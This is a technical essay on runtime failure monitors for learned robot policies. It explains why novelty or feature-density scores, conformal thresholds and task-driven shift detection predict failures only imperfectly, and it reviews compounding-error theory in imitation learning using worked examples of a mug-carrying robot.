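# Novelty and failure in learned robot policies: harmless changes of scene, failures in familiar ones, and what a novelty score can detect

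## What a novelty score measures and what counts as a failure

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules. In imitation learning, the examples are demonstrations in which a person steers a robot arm through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions in similar situations. These policies can fold towels, stack blocks and push chairs under tables. They also fail, often without obvious warning, so a robot that works near people or breakable things needs a way to stop or call for help.

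A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when an attempt appears to be going wrong. Many monitors do this by measuring novelty. They compare the policy's internal representation of the current scene with those from past successes, and raise the alarm when the difference grows too large. They do this because neural networks tend to be unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. But a policy may complete its task in a scene unlike any in its training data, and may fail at the same task in a scene that the data cover well. How useful a novelty alarm is depends on how common these two situations are. It also depends on the definitions of "novel" and "failure", which vary more than one would expect.

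### From camera image to alarm

A policy runs in a loop. On each pass it takes in one or more camera images, the robot's own position and, in some systems, a written instruction. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out only the beginning of the chunk before the next pass produces a new one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated test task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The policy predicts 16 movements at a time, and the robot executes the first 8. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies built on a pretrained model of images and text, work the same way. One complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit, is called a rollout.

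The network condenses each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses to compute the action. In the T-block task, a color image of nearly 800,000 values becomes an embedding of 64 numbers. Monitors usually work on these numbers rather than the pixels, partly because distances and probability distributions are hard to model for inputs as large as images, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Römer and colleagues add that the image encoder is trained together with the policy, so its output tends to leave out details that do not matter for the actions; their own novelty score performed much worse on raw images. However, training does not force the encoder to drop every irrelevant detail, and the details it keeps can affect the novelty score.

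A feature-density score is a number that grows as an embedding becomes less typical of those seen in successful rollouts or demonstrations. The main kinds differ in how they describe "typical":

- Mahalanobis distance fits one Gaussian cloud to the stored embeddings and measures how far a new one lies from the center, with more weight on directions in which the cloud is narrow. For an embedding z, mean μ and covariance Σ, its square is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
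- Nearest-neighbor scores average the distance from the new embedding to the k closest stored ones.
- Cluster scores group the stored embeddings and measure the distance to the nearest group's center.
- Flow-based density trains a network to carry successful embeddings onto standard Gaussian noise; an embedding that lands far from the center of the noise scores high.
- Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another, frozen and random, on successful data. The score is the copying error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. (Strictly this is not a density, but it serves the same purpose.)

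The embedding can come from different depths of the network. Römer and colleagues take it from the encoder, near the input. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to the last layer before the actions, computing one distance for each future movement in the chunk and keeping the largest. Neither method's formula includes anything about the task's goal, so the score can track failure only to the extent that unusual embeddings and failures occur together.

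Such scores are attractive because they need no examples of failure. Seligmann and colleagues call collecting failed rollouts costly and potentially unsafe. Somebody has to let a robot repeatedly drop, jam or collide with things, and then label the results. The variety of failures is an even bigger obstacle. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues show six ways a single policy fails to put a square on a peg: it never picks the square up, lets it slip early, lets it slip late, or leaves it tilted on the peg in one of three ways. A detector that learned from some of these might well miss the others.

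Some recent monitors use stored failures as well as successes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both test scores that subtract the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes. An embedding far from both can get a middling score because the two large distances cancel. Such a score therefore measures resemblance to known failures more than novelty.

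### Failure as an outcome, and the four cases

Römer and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the policy does not complete the task within the time limit. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses essentially the same definition. The details vary by task and are somewhat arbitrary. The T-block must overlap its target by at least 90 percent. A robot folding a rope into a pretzel has 70 passes of the loop, a limit that Römer and colleagues took from the longest successful rollout in their test set. In a spill-cleaning task, Xu and colleagues require the robot both to wipe up the liquid and to put the towel back where it was.

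An outcome label doesn't record how the robot reached the outcome. Xu and colleagues observe that successes in changed scenes are often slow or jittery, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. The suggestion has some merit, since an owner may not want a robot that moves jerkily. But relabeling a success as a failure after the monitor has flagged it turns a false alarm into a correct one by definition. To compare novelty with failure, researchers have to decide what counts as a failure before they look at the scores.

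From here on, I use an invented example of a kitchen robot that has 60 seconds to move a mug from the counter to a shelf. All of its demonstrations show white ceramic mugs on a bare wooden counter. The scene can be familiar or novel, and the robot can succeed or fail, which gives four cases. For each case, the table shows what an alarm would do if it detected novelty perfectly and nothing else.

| Case | What happens | Ideal novelty alarm | As a failure alarm |
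|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | White mug, bare counter; the mug reaches the shelf | Silent | Correct |
| Novel success | A checked tablecloth covers the counter; the mug reaches the shelf | Sounds | False alarm |
| Familiar failure | White mug, bare counter; the fingers close too high on the handle and the mug drops | Silent | Missed failure |
| Novel failure | A glass mug; the fingers keep closing beside it until time runs out | Sounds | Correct |

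The tablecloth is an example of harmless novelty, which papers also call benign OOD or benign shift. The entry for the dropped mug needs a qualification, because a real score may well rise once the mug has broken and the scene looks unlike anything in the demonstrations. The alarm then counts as a detection, even though it comes after the mug has broken.

Real test sets contain all four cases, with successes and failures in both familiar and novel scenes. In a block-sorting task from Römer and colleagues, 89 of 100 rollouts succeeded in unchanged scenes, and about 171 of 300 succeeded after the experimenters altered the blocks or the target boxes. In the T-block task, the policy failed in 90 of 150 unchanged scenes.

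### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Most papers use "out-of-distribution", or OOD, where the table has "novel". Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of OOD. Authors use it to mean at least four different things.

Often, "OOD" means that the experimenter changed the scene. Römer and colleagues sort their rollouts this way, which requires no inspection of images or embeddings. But the criterion is crude. If the experimenter replaces the white mug with another from the same box, the rollout counts as OOD even though the two mugs look identical on camera. The boundary can be unclear even in careful work. Xu and colleagues treat a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it as OOD, but they report in their main text that crumpled towels make up under about 15 percent of the training data, and in a caption that the data contain none.

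Novelty can also mean that the image is unusual. The tablecloth changes a large share of the pixels, but if the encoder has learned to ignore the surface under the mug, the embedding barely changes and a feature-density score stays low, as it should.

An unusual embedding is the only one of the four that a feature-density score measures. If the gripper drifts a centimeter to the side of its normal approach in an otherwise unchanged scene, few pixels change, but the embedding may still shift a good deal because the policy uses the offset between gripper and mug to choose its next movement.

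Finally, a physical property that the camera cannot see may have changed. A film of dish soap on the handle, for example, would not change the image or the embedding until the mug began to slide. In their rope task, Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends, so it crept back toward its earlier shape after the robot laid it down. This was not visible in the first images, only several passes later, once one end of the rope was on the table. Two of the ten failures in that task came from such rotations.

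Sinha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to any given input stays the same, as with the tablecloth. Under concept shift, the correct response to a given input changes, for instance because of something unobserved. If there is soap on the handle, the robot needs a firmer grip even though the picture is the same. Sinha and colleagues also use the term "domain of competence" for the range of inputs on which a model's individual predictions deserve confidence. An input can fall outside that range without any shift if inputs like it were rare in a finite training set. An example would be a mug whose handle faces the wall, in a kitchen where the demonstrators recorded that position only twice.

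Xu and colleagues go further and define failed trajectories as OOD, reasoning that demonstrations consist of successes. Taken literally, this means no failure can be familiar, since no demonstration shows a dropped mug. The definition holds for the moment of the drop, but it does not establish that the embedding was already unusual while the fingers were closing a few millimeters too high, when a warning would have been useful. Other work is more cautious. Agia notes that observational differences may not always result in policy failure, and Seligmann and colleagues call novelty-based detection insufficient, partly because some failures occur without any obvious visual anomaly.

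### Setting the alarm level

A score needs a threshold, and when only successes are available, the usual way to set one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits by ranking past cases. The simplest version uses M successful rollouts that played no part in fitting the score. It records the highest score in each rollout, because the monitor can raise a false alarm on every pass of the loop. It then sorts the M maxima from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the one at rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the tolerable false-alarm rate.

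With 50 rollouts and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. The maximum of a new success under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8 percent. With ten rollouts, the number that both Agia and Römer and colleagues used on real robots, the formula gives no finite threshold for any δ below 1/11, about 9 percent. The bound applies only to new successes under the calibration conditions, not to successes in novel scenes or to failures.

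There are several variants. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at each time step to the average score of past successes at that step, plus a margin. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because their rollouts differ too much in length for a step-by-step comparison. Römer and colleagues add up the score over a window of recent passes, so that a single odd image does not set off the alarm. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) requires several threshold crossings in a row, and it chooses the threshold on a tenth of its pooled rollouts, including failures, to hold false alarms near 10 percent. It therefore needs recorded failures, and the main convenience of a success-only monitor is that it does not.

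### Measuring a monitor

The standard measures treat a failed rollout as a positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successes in which it never raises one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, gets 0.5 regardless of the proportion of rollouts that fail. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so chance performance is also 0.5.

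All of these depend on how many familiar and novel rollouts the test set holds. With 25 mug rollouts in each of the four cases, the ideal novelty alarm from the table catches half the failures and stays silent in half the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If instead 90 of 100 successes are familiar and 90 of 100 failures are novel, the same alarm has a balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9, although what it detects has not changed. A high figure may therefore reflect a test set in which novelty and failure nearly coincide, so one needs to know the set's composition before drawing strong conclusions from the figure.

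Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout, often given as a fraction of the time limit. The average usually covers only the failures that the monitor caught. Detection time means little by itself, because a monitor that raises an alarm on the first pass of every rollout has a perfect one. Waiting until the last pass can make a monitor very accurate, but most successful rollouts have ended by then, so a simple timer would do nearly as well. Xu and colleagues therefore compare detection time with the average length of a successful rollout. Römer and colleagues include it in their accuracy measure by scoring each caught failure as 1 minus its normalized detection time, so an alarm 45 seconds into the mug robot's 60-second limit scores 0.25.

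## Why low density does not imply a high risk of failure

A feature-density score estimates how common an embedding is among successful attempts. A failure monitor needs a different quantity, the probability that the attempt will fail given the current embedding. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p_s(z) be the density of embedding z among successes, p_f(z) its density among failures, and π the overall share of attempts that fail. Then

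P(failure | z) = π p_f(z) / [π p_f(z) + (1 − π) p_s(z)]

A score fitted only to successes estimates p_s(z) but not p_f(z). Suppose the mug robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails 100 times. A checked tablecloth appears in 9 of the 900 successes and 1 of the 100 failures. A glass mug also appears in 9 successes, but in 30 failures. Both are equally rare among successes, yet the risk of failure is 10 percent with the tablecloth and 77 percent with the glass mug.

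An alarm at low density therefore relies on the unstated assumption that p_f(z), the density of failures, is roughly uniform over the embedding space. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite an older interpretation of a density threshold as a comparison between the data and a uniform background. In a failure monitor, the background stands for the failures, and a set of successes cannot show whether they are spread evenly.

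### Two kitchens with the same data

Suppose the mug robot works in two kitchens with the same demonstrations and calibration rollouts, and therefore the same monitor. Somebody covers the counter in each kitchen with a tablecloth in the same checked pattern. In the first kitchen the cloth lies flat, and the robot puts the mug on the shelf every time. In the second the cloth has a loose weave that the camera cannot resolve, and the robot's fingers catch in it, tipping the mug over every time.

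Until the fingers touch the cloth, the images are the same in both kitchens, and so are the novelty scores. If the monitor raises an alarm in a fraction a of these scenes, its false-alarm rate is a in the first kitchen and its miss rate is 1 − a in the second. The two rates always add up to 1, so the monitor does no better than one that raises alarms at random. A better density model or more images of tablecloths wouldn't change this. The monitor may react once the cloth bunches up and the images begin to differ, but the mug is already tipping by then.

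Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general form of this argument for classifiers. They assume complete knowledge of the old inputs with their correct labels, and of the new inputs without labels. Even then, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new inputs can be worked out only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves one possible relation between new inputs and labels. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In one of their examples, the same new inputs could have arisen from a change in the mix of classes or in the mix of inputs, and every classifier's error rate differs between the two cases.

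Their theorem concerns average accuracy, but the impossibility also applies to a monitor that evaluates single attempts. If a monitor gave the correct failure probability for every scene, we could calculate the average accuracy from those probabilities.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. They construct two worlds that have the same old labeled data and the same new unlabeled inputs. In one of them, a class also occurs in a region where its scores are high. Any rule that meets the target in both worlds, even a randomized one, must return needlessly large sets in the other. A robot monitor that guards against the loosely woven cloth would similarly raise false alarms wherever the cloth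 is harmless.

These results assume that the shift can take any form. Both groups point out that the problem becomes solvable under stronger assumptions, such as covariate shift, where the right response to each input stays the same. But covariate shift in Garg and colleagues' sense also requires every new input to lie within the range of the old ones. If a robot has met tablecloths before, even occasionally, its past performance with them could be used to estimate its risk of failure now. No such record exists for scenes outside the data, which are the ones for which people want a novelty alarm.

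Real shifts may still be much milder than the worst case. Garg and colleagues also devised a practical method that predicts a classifier's accuracy from the share of new inputs on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. So novelty or low confidence may well track failure in a particular family of scenes, but that relationship is empirical and has to be checked against outcomes from those scenes.

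### Are failures out-of-distribution by definition?

The usual way around the problem is to assume, as Xu and colleagues do, that failed trajectories are OOD because demonstrations consist of successes. Even if this is true, it only means that a perfect novelty detector would miss no failures. Most novel attempts could still succeed, so a novelty alarm would not show that failure is likely.

The premise is also about whole trajectories, which most scores don't cover. Xu and colleagues compute their score from only the two most recent observations, to keep it from overfitting to past data. Suppose the mug robot stops with its open fingers around the handle and stays there until time runs out. No demonstration contains such a pause, so the trajectory is certainly unusual. But every demonstration passes through that position, so each pair of observations may look normal. A score that covers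 a longer history could detect the pause, but it would need more data to describe what normal histories look like.

Successful demonstrations can also include moments when something goes wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' hardware tests, a person pulls the towel away while the robot is folding it. The policy can still succeed because the training data sometimes include recoveries from such disturbances. These recoveries help the policy, but they also lower the novelty scores of the states just before a failure.

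### What an embedding leaves out

Every score discussed so far is a function of the embedding, so two observations with the same embedding get the same score, however different their outcomes. Suppose all the demonstrations used empty mugs. Training did not require the encoder to represent the water level, so it may map a full mug to the same embedding as an empty one. The policy then grips the full mug as gently as an empty one, and the heavier mug slips. The same missing information prevents the monitor from detecting the failure, because both mugs get the same score.

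*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the full range of possible overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases. If the two score distributions are identical, no threshold can separate the cases, even with unlimited data, whereas some threshold separates them perfectly if the distributions don't overlap at all. Most real scores fall between these extremes, and the amount of overlap determines how many false alarms one must accept for a given miss rate. More calibration rollouts make the threshold more precise, but to reduce the overlap the monitor needs other information, such as the force on the fingers.

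### How coordinates change density

Density has a further weakness that remains when the embedding contains everything relevant. It depends on the units and coordinates in which the network happens to express that information. If an invertible function f turns an embedding x into z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes according to

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

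Suppose a network's embedding is a single number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a density score rates the first point as nine times as unusual as the second. If another network stores x² instead, we divide by the derivative, 2x, and the new density is 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere. The score then cannot distinguish the two points. If a third network stores x⁴, the density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is 50 at the first point and about 0.6 at the second, so the ranking reverses. All three embeddings contain the same information, and a policy could compute the same actions from any of them.

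The squaring step is an example of a general method. Replacing each number with its cumulative probability, the share of the data below it, makes any continuous one-dimensional distribution uniform. Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. For almost any assignment of positive scores to points, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density at each point equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

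The second statement applies to flow-based scores. Many maps carry successful embeddings onto the same Gaussian noise, but they can place different points near its center. Mahalanobis distance at least stays the same under a linear change of coordinates, though not under a curved one like the squaring above.

One objection is that training shapes policy embeddings for choosing actions, so distances in them may reflect what matters for the task. This is plausible, and it probably explains part of the practical success of such scores. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even if a representation is compact and contains only task-relevant information, a change of coordinates can still rearrange the densities. Their proofs show that a density score comes with no guarantee, but they don't show that networks trained in the usual way produce coordinates that make the score misleading. The proofs also assume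 that every possible point has some positive density. A point with zero density among successes keeps zero density in any coordinates, although Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions separate so cleanly, since a little sensor noise is enough to make them overlap.

The ratio p_f(z)/p_s(z) does not have this problem, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Bayes' rule also requires this ratio. But estimating it requires either recorded failures or an explicit guess about where failures lie, and the reason for using density was to avoid both.

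### A perfect novelty detector

Even detecting novelty is difficult in theory. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to do it under certain conditions, though they add that some of these conditions may not hold in some practical cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to some cases in which familiar and novel data do not overlap. We can usefully set these limits aside and ask how well a flawless novelty detector would predict failure.

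Let q be the share of rollouts in novel scenes, r₁ the failure rate in those scenes and r₀ the failure rate in familiar ones. The detector raises an alarm in every novel rollout and in no other. Its precision, the share of alarms followed by failure, is simply r₁. Its true positive rate is

TPR = q r₁ / [q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀]

If 200 of 1,000 rollouts are novel, with r₁ = 30 percent and r₀ = 10 percent, then 60 failures occur in novel scenes and 80 in familiar ones. The detector catches 60 of the 140 failures, or 43 percent, and raises 140 false alarms. Novelty is informative here, since novel rollouts fail three times as often as familiar ones. Random alarms would have a precision of only 14 percent. Still, the detector misses more than half of the failures, and 70 percent of its alarms are false.

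The next table varies the failure rate in novel scenes and keeps everything else fixed. The detector raises 200 alarms in each row.

| Failure rate in novel scenes | Failures caught | False alarms | TPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 of 260 | 20 | 69% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 60 of 140 | 140 | 43% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 20 of 100 | 180 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 10 of 90 | 190 | 11% | 0.45 |

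The rows can be read as successive versions of a policy that generalizes increasingly well. The detector identifies novel scenes perfectly in every row, but its precision in predicting failure drops from 90 to 5 percent. Once the policy does as well in novel scenes as in familiar ones, the detector predicts failure no better than chance. A novelty alarm is most useful for a policy that is very reliable in familiar scenes and poor in novel ones. If r₀ were 2 percent instead of 10 in the second row, the detector would catch 60 of 76 failures, though its precision would still be only 30 percent.

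Published success rates allow the same calculation for real test sets. In Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, a perfect detector of altered scenes would flag about 129 of 140 failures but also 171 of 260 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.59 in their block-stacking task and 0.56 in their T-block task. An actual novelty score can do better, because a failing robot may drift into unfamiliar states even in an unaltered scene.

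A policy can even fail more often on familiar inputs than on novel ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on five simulated tasks. The model failed in 43 of 100 attempts with normal images and in none of 100 attempts with altered colors. A perfect detector of the color change would have raised 100 false alarms and missed all 43 failures. The difference is surprisingly large and all the runs used one random seed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

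An imperfect novelty detector's precision is a weighted average of r₁ and r₀, and so cannot exceed the larger of the two, as long as its alarms depend on the outcome only through whether the scene is novel. To exceed that limit, a score has to separate failures from successes within the novel scenes or within the familiar ones.

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Suppose an alarm stops the robot and always prevents the failure. At a precision of 30 percent, there are 7 unnecessary stops for every 3 prevented failures, so the alarm is worth having if a failure is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. At 5 percent, a failure must be more than 19 times as bad. A robot that carries boiling water might easily meet that condition, but one that sorts plastic blocks probably would not.

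### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal thresholds can make these alarms seem more certain than they are. The thresholds guarantee only that a new successful run under the calibration conditions has at most a δ chance of triggering an alarm.

The conformal guarantee would hold even if the score were a random number with no connection to the robot. With δ at 10 percent, the monitor would raise an alarm in at most about 10 percent of successes, and it would catch failures at the same rate, by chance. Failures whose scores resemble those of the calibration successes will seldom trigger an alarm. Successes on a checked tablecloth may trigger one every time without violating the guarantee, because they do not come from the calibration conditions. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the recognition of successes and that a bound on missed failures would require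 failure data.

The guarantee has further conditions that robot studies often meet only in part:

- The rollouts used for calibration should play no part in fitting the score. Römer and colleagues used the same ones for both and reported that this worked well. The type of threshold that gave their full method its best results also lies outside their proof.
- New rollouts must be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, meaning that their order carries no information. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on unfamiliar ones, where by its own account the assumption holds only approximately. Its support for this is that the scores of successful attempts looked similar across the two groups, which is reassuring for those tasks but proves nothing about others.
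- Mahato and Ren set their threshold at a percentile of scores from normal runs and describe it as a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee, since conformal guarantees need not survive a change in the conditions of use.

The number of successful calibration rollouts also limits how low the tolerable false-alarm rate δ can be set. A rate of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 successes, which is 9 for 10 percent, 19 for 5 percent and 99 for 1 percent. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the minimum of 19 successes per task for a δ of 5 percent, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

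With only ten rollouts, a user has almost no choice of false-alarm rate. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten settings of the target rate δ, from 10 percent down to 1 percent, and on their real robots the standard formula gives a finite threshold only at 10 percent. Software can return the largest available score instead, but the expected false-alarm rate is then 1/11, about 9 percent, even if the user asked for 1 percent. Thresholds that change over the course of a rollout can raise this minimum further, because they use some of the rollouts to estimate the average curve. If five of the ten remain for setting the margin, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/6, or 17 percent.

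These rates are also averages over many possible calibration sets, but an owner has only one. If the threshold is the largest of ten scores, there is about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten fall in the lower 80 percent of the distribution, which would put the true false-alarm rate above 20 percent. The owner needs 29 successes to be 95 percent sure that the true rate is below 10 percent.

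A warning system can guarantee a limit on the share of failures it misses, but this requires examples of failure. Luo and colleagues apply conformal prediction to recorded unsafe cases instead of safe ones. With n such cases and a setting of ε, their system misses at most a share ε + 1/(n + 1) of new unsafe cases of the same kind. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 percent therefore takes at least 20 examples, and they found that about 30 were enough to keep false alarms low in practice. They also prove that with nine unsafe examples, a system that uses only the ranking of scores cannot guarantee this miss rate without raising false alarms in at least half of the safe cases.

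Thirty failures are few enough to somewhat weaken the argument that failure data are impractical to collect. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights of a simulated quadcopter together with safe ones. Using both kept the guaranteed miss rate and produced fewer false alarms than using either alone. Collecting enough failures is easier than ensuring that future failures resemble the recorded ones, which the guarantee also requires. For example, if a monitor is calibrated on mugs that slip, the guarantee does not cover mugs that tip over.

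### Defining shift by task performance

One response to these difficulties is to redefine "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts new conditions as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than under the training conditions. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the expected cost is the failure rate. A new tablecloth, or any other change that does not raise the failure rate, is then within distribution by definition.

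The method has two stages. First, it trains the policy in a way that yields an upper bound on its expected cost under the training conditions. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned program can do on new cases than on its training cases:

C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R

Here π denotes the policy, C_D(π) its expected cost under the training conditions, and C_S(π) its average cost in the m environments used for training. The margin √R shrinks as m grows and widens as training moves the policy farther from its starting point. The bound holds with a probability the user chooses, which was 99 percent in the experiments.

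Next, the robot makes n attempts under the new conditions and records its average cost. Let τ be the amount by which this average exceeds the bound. If the new conditions were no harder than the old ones, the probability of so high an average would be at most exp(−2nτ²). When this limit falls below 5 percent, the detector reports a shift. A second version of the detector uses confidence intervals and can guarantee both its false-positive and false-negative rates, but it returns "unknown" in borderline cases.

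Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp 500 different mugs and obtained an upper bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, their task-driven detector signaled a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. In a second experiment, a drone flew between obstacles. One set of new environments arranged the obstacles differently, but the drone's expected cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors based on the confidence of the policy's output signaled a shift in 100 and 98.6 percent of the test batches, compared with 0.1 percent for the task-driven detectors. The task-driven detectors also detected a strong wind from a fan, although wind does not appear in the drone's depth images. The comparison did not include a feature-density score, but such a score, computed from the same images, could not have detected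 the wind directly.

The detector uses recorded outcomes from the new scenes, the information missing from the example of the two kitchens. These outcomes take time to collect. With a bound of 0.1, the detector can raise an alarm only after two failures, even if the robot fails at every attempt. If the robot fails 30 percent of the time in the new scenes, as in the earlier calculation, the detector needs about 38 attempts, including about 11 failures. On the real drone, ten flights through narrower gaps were not enough to declare a shift with 95 percent confidence.

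Training also requires a lot of data. The drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to prepare the policy and another 10,000 to compute the bound. Someone must also score each attempt, which is easy for grasping an object but harder for folding a towel neatly.

A more basic limitation is that the method evaluates batches of attempts. It can show that a kitchen has become harder for the robot, but it cannot predict whether the robot is about to drop the mug it is holding. It also doesn't detect failures under familiar conditions, because the bound already allows for them. A robot that has always dropped one mug in ten can continue to do so without triggering an alarm. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions might use predicted costs, so that the robot would not have to fail before the method detects a problem. Such predictions would again require an assumption about how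 outcomes in new scenes relate to those in old ones.

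## Compounding errors: how a familiar start can end in failure

A robot can reach an unfamiliar situation in an unchanged scene, because its own actions determine what it sees next. If the mug robot moves slightly too far left, the next image shows the gripper too far left of the mug. The demonstrations may contain few such images, so the next movement may be worse, and the one after that worse still. Researchers call this compounding error. It is the main theoretical reason to expect a failing rollout to look novel before it fails. Whether a density score can detect this drift before the failure depends on how fast the errors grow and where they take the robot.

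### The quadratic bound and DAgger

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and an error is any action that differs from the demonstrator's. Let e be the policy's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator encounters, which a test on held-out demonstrations roughly measures. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most eT². The bound grows with T² because the first error can occur at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it.

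If the chance of an error at each step is e = 0.01 and a rollout lasts T = 100 steps, the chance of a rollout without errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so 63 percent of rollouts contain at least one error. If the first error spoils its own step and every later one, the expected number of spoiled steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, or about 37. If the robot could undo each error immediately, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

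The bound is useless at this error rate, since eT² is 100 and a rollout has only 100 steps. At lower rates it describes the growth better. With e = 0.0001, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 0.5 for T = 100 and 2 for T = 200, so doubling the task's length quadruples the number. The share of rollouts with an error grows more slowly and never exceeds eT. The second factor of T appears only because an early failure spoils more steps than a late one, which a success-or-failure label does not record.

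Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost grows quadratically in some problems, and show when it grows more slowly. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the error rate measured in the situations that the policy itself brings about. If a demonstrator could correct the gripper's position within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly. If the mug has already broken, u is about as large as the number of steps left.

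Training on demonstrations alone does not ensure a low error rate in the policy's own situations. The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into. (The expert may control some of the steps in early rounds.)
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each recorded situation, and add these pairs to the data.
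4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

With enough data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT produces at least one policy whose extra cost is at most uTe plus a constant. Here e is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Step 3 is laborious with a physical robot because someone has to specify the right movement while the arm is already doing something else. Some later variants use an alarm to decide when a person should take over.

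### What newer theory changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the quadratic growth is partly an artifact of the older analysis. The paper studies behavior cloning (training on demonstrations alone) with a loss based on the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action. It counts rollouts that contain any disagreement between the policy and the demonstrator, rather than counting wrong steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of rollouts with a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The error measured on demonstrations therefore carries over to the policy's own rollouts without an extra factor of T.

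For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

8R ln(40N) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of candidate policies and R the largest possible total cost of a rollout. If only success or failure counts, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out. With a million candidates, 1,400 demonstrations would keep the failure rate within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. In two experiments, with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

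The result assumes that one of the candidates reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and that the policy uses the same network at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, querying the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, cannot in general improve on the bound. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random and each step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically with the length of the task.

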